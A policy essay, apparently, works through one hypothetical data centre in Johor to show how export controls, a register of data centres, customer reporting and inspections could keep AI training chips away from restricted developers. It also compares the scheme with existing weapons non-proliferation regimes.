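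A seller might ship 20,000 unlisted chips to a data centre and later say it thought the buyer ran a small web-hosting business. At present, officials would have to search the seller's emails for evidence that it knew otherwise. If the seller had to check the site's declaration before shipping, and the declaration gave a capacity of 50 megawatts, that excuse would fail. The seller could check by submitting the site's registration number and the size of the order to the register, and would learn only whether the site had declared room for that many chips.

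*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious combination of chip registries, customer identification, export controls and hardware that stops working after a set number of operations, so that governments could halt large training runs. One author is from the campaign group PauseAI. The paper acknowledges that the hardware is not ready, but a system without it could start much sooner.

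### One data centre, from declaration to inspection

Suppose Malaysia and the United States agree to run a combined system. Malaysia requires large data centres to declare themselves and report on their customers. The United States adds a clause to the EAR covering frontier training for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips, listed or not, for that training, or uses installed chips for it, needs a licence.

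An operator in Johor then builds a data centre with 50 megawatts of computing equipment and fills it with unlisted chips that have the H20's specifications. If the chips take 80 per cent of the power, the site has room for:

50 million watts × 0.8 ÷ 400 watts = 100,000 chips

The operator declares the site before switching the chips on, giving its name, the address, the power supply and a range for combined TPP. The site's actual combined TPP is about 237 million, almost 20 times the 12 million limit in section 744.24. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, the chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 196 days. None of this is suspicious in itself. An American seller may ship to a declared site without a licence unless it knows of a forbidden use, but it needs a licence for any large order to an undeclared site. Operators therefore have a reason to declare even if Malaysia has few inspectors.

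Next, the operator checks the identity and ownership of every customer that rents more than 1 million TPP, or about 420 of these chips, and reports each customer's use monthly to the Malaysian authorities, who share the reports with BIS. The unfinished 2024 US proposal on cloud customers would have required similar identity checks. The low limit makes it harder to hide a project by splitting it among providers. The developer that divided its 120-day run among 33 providers would now appear in all 33 providers' reports, and would need at least 386 providers to stay out of them. It could still use a different subsidiary for each contract, but officials would have the subsidiaries' names.

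One customer, a Singapore company that says it runs a translation app, rents 80,000 of the chips. Its first monthly report shows up to:

80,000 × 148 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report such totals twice a year. That would be too slow here, because after six months the customer could have performed 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, three quarters of a 10²⁶ run.

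The operator's file also shows that the company has annual revenue of $3 million, while the rental costs about $58 million a month at an assumed $1 per chip-hour. The company will not name its ultimate parent. Under the new clause, when a customer above 12 million TPP raises two such flags and explains neither, officials presume that it is training a frontier model for a company from a restricted country. The customer then has to show otherwise, as under the existing presumption for foundries. Officials notify the operator and its chip suppliers, who can no longer say they were unaware of the risk.

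The customer might not answer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach, and that inspectors can also presume the refusal hides a more serious breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

In this case the customer admits that its parent is an AI developer in Hangzhou, and says it wants the chips only to serve users of an existing model. The operator applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, using the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips as a template. That rule requires the exporter to describe the site's physical security and to list any intended remote users who are in, or have a parent in, any of eight places, including China and Russia. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the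 licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Officials would have to tighten that condition here, because the licence would name the parent in Hangzhou. They might approve the rental for a year on condition that the customer does no training on the chips.

Some months later, inspectors visit. They count the chips and test a sample, since a smuggler might have left dummy servers behind. They also check that the operator has accounted for all the computing time. If its records show 20,000 chips idle while the site draws its full 50 megawatts, almost 8 megawatts is unexplained. If the customer has been training after all, BIS can revoke the licence and block new chips, and Malaysia can order the operator to cut the customer off that day, before the run is finished.

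The system would work less well against a more careful customer. If the Singapore company had been a bank with billions in revenue, the rental would not have looked out of proportion. The Hangzhou developer could also have gone to a country outside the agreement and bought unlisted chips from a seller that American officials could not reach.

### Which checks exist now

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared uses are what the operator says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden sites. The table lists tools for these tasks. Its readiness ratings draw on Ansari and on Avellar and Grunewald, who relied on published evidence and their own judgement, not on tests.

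| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-business check | Whether the customer plausibly needs so much computing power | Available now | A front company with a real business can pass |
| On-site inspection | How many working chips are at the site | In use | Slow and costly; reveals little about past use |
| Random return of chips | Whether particular chips are still in the country | Possible within about a year | Someone may swap serial numbers |
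| Location check by signal delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Prototype exists | Works only once chips are installed and connected |
| Workload evidence from power and usage data | Whether a job looks like training | Works with cooperative operators | Customers may disguise their work |
| Replay of training logs | Whether the logged steps produce the claimed model | Needs research | Someone may design data to fool the replay |
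| Hardware licence | Whether a chip has permission to run | Needs research | Owners may tamper with the chip |

In a location check, a server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip replies using a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes at most 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals little about the chip's location, since the network may be slow or the operator may have added a delay. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

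NVIDIA is developing a system to check its chips' locations and will reportedly introduce it on its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H20. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. At the Johor site, a location check would show that the chips had stayed in Malaysia, but not who was renting them.

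Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If 10 per cent of the 100,000 chips had gone elsewhere, 30 requests would almost certainly reveal it:

Chance of asking for at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 1 per cent were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The burden on the operator would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre that physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate the Johor site would replace 450 chips a year anyway.

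Establishing what the chips have been doing is harder. Power and usage readings can show whether a job looks like training, but only if nobody falsifies them. A stronger method is proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector then reruns the training between a few of the saved copies and checks that the results match. A developer could hand over honest logs for a small model and hide a large one, so the inspector would also have to check that the logged work accounts for all the site's computing time. The inspector would need a separate cluster that both sides trusted. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting data or code designed to fool a partial rerun is an unsolved problem.

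Hardware licences would let officials enforce a decision without the operator's help. The chip would need a coded permit that the authorities renewed periodically. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip's performance would fall to 1 per cent of normal when the permit ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build such functions into chips, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chips already in Johor would not have these functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem.

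Governments can act before all this research is finished. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues add that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with little preparation, although it is unclear how well these would work if only a few loyal people knew of a violation.

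Officials would have to look for undeclared data centres as well as inspect declared ones, for example by comparing chip sales and electricity use with the register. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities it knew about and missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

### Rules among suppliers and rules for everyone

The Johor system depends on Malaysia's consent, and Malaysia might ask why American officials should decide who uses a data centre on its territory. The law on weapons of mass destruction offers two kinds of answer: agreements among supplier states on what to withhold from others, and treaties and Security Council resolutions that impose duties on all the states they bind.

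The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is the closest thing to a universal duty to control exports. It binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for sensitive items in production, use, storage and transport, and to control their export, including through "end-user controls". Like the Johor system, the resolution therefore combines domestic accounting with trade controls.

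Resolution 1540 does not clearly require a catch-all, however. The duties in paragraph 3 concern weapons and "related materials", which the resolution defines as items that could be used for such weapons and are covered by a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A good on no list falls outside that definition. The H20 is a borderline case, since it appears in an American control-list entry that rarely requires a licence. *UNSCR1540 Operative Paragraph 3* (2024), from the UN crime and justice research institute UNICRI, nevertheless lists a catch-all clause separately from end-user controls among the measures under the paragraph. States also choose their own lists. According to the World Trade Organization, neither the resolution nor its monitoring committee requires any particular one.

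The duty concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery, so a civilian training run would not trigger it. The resolution also has a weak claim to represent all states. The Arms Control Association notes that many people were sceptical because the Security Council's 15 members, rather than the General Assembly's 191, had approved it, though they did so unanimously.

The supplier groups say more about unlisted goods. The Australia Group, which Western governments formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, expects members to have a catch-all for unlisted items meant for chemical or biological weapons and to tell each other when they refuse a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, recommends that exporters make sure unlisted goods bound for a country under a UN or regional arms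 embargo are not for a military end use. Neither commitment would cover the translation company. Wassenaar's decisions are only politically binding, as the WTO explains, and they need consensus. Russia is a member, so the group is unlikely to agree on a new clause for AI soon.

Developing states have argued with the Australia Group for decades about whether such controls are compatible with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XI bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement argue that a country that has declared its factories and accepted inspections has shown its good faith and should not need permission from a group it does not belong to. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the treaty, Australia told them that the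 group's members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied. The group has continued and added to its lists since then, and India, a longtime critic, joined in 2018.

The Australia Group replies that the treaty also forbids members from helping anyone make chemical weapons, and that a government cannot comply without checking exports. In its June 2002 statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the group said that applying licences without discrimination lets legitimate trade grow. In its guidelines, it refers directly to Article XI and says it does not intend to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons.

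That wording is central to the dispute because Article XI protects trade for peaceful purposes, but many chemicals that farmers buy could also contribute to a weapon. The guidelines contain no commitment about those sales. Developing states have the better reading of what the treaty was meant to offer its members, but the suppliers are right that inspectors who visit 3 per cent of plants a year cannot guarantee that a buyer is honest.

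Malaysia would face the same problem if it declared its data centres, opened them to inspection and still saw American officials refuse chips. An agreement could avoid some of the resentment by promising to let declared sites with clean records receive unlisted chips without a licence, and to explain any exception. Baker and colleagues expect that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could let American companies sell more of them. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, because governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

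The United States would also have to declare its own data centres. A 50-megawatt site in Texas could follow the same rules on declarations, customer reports and inspections. But the export clause would not cover American companies training at home, so equal treatment would also require a domestic limit on training.

### Cost, secrecy and abuse

The paperwork would probably cost less than the delays. In its January 2026 rule, BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year and only 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or 17 minutes each. That seems far too low for an application with a list of remote users and evidence about American supply, but even a hundred hours of a lawyer's time would be a trivial expense for the Johor site. At Epoch AI's average price for the H20, the site's chips cost about $1.1 billion. If they last five years, leaving them all idle for 45 days during a licence review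 would waste about $28 million. The operator could avoid most of that by applying while it was still building. A customer that wanted chips next week could not apply that early, so officials would need a short deadline for such cases.

The fixed costs would be harder for small operators to bear, which is a reason to exempt them. BIS already lacks staff, and monthly reports on every customer above 1 million TPP would produce a lot of data. Software could compare the reports, and private auditors could do many of the inspections, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

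Secrecy is a harder problem. A rival could learn from the customer reports when a developer had begun a large project, and Malaysian officials would have to protect information about companies from many countries. The system could keep customer names out of the site register and give inspectors totals instead of code. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to uses of thousands of chips for several months and using technology that preserves confidentiality, but that technology is not ready for the largest jobs. According to Ansari, the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 can verify work on a single chip, but as of April 2026 such systems did not yet support work spread over many chips. Until they do, an inspector who wants to know exactly what a customer trained will have to see information the customer would prefer to keep secret.

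Honest operators also have reason to fear that officials will use their declarations against them. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) objects that BIS's threat to put foreign companies on the Entity List without a violation could punish companies that lacked the knowledge the law requires. If the Johor operator thought its monthly reports might lead to such a listing, it would have reason to omit information. The agreement could forbid BIS to list an operator on the basis of its own truthful reports, as long as the operator stopped serving a customer when told to.

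Officials might also use the system for bargaining, as they appear to have done with the letters on chip-design software in 2025. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. In Johor, that could mean neither government could cut off a customer alone. The process would be slower, and Malaysia might protect a profitable tenant. But it would be easier to accept than a hardware licence that let Washington switch off the chips remotely, a power Ansari thinks many states would find unacceptable.

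The operator would still need somewhere to appeal if BIS refused a licence for reasons unrelated to the training. The two governments could create a joint panel to hear appeals, since American courts have little power to review such decisions.
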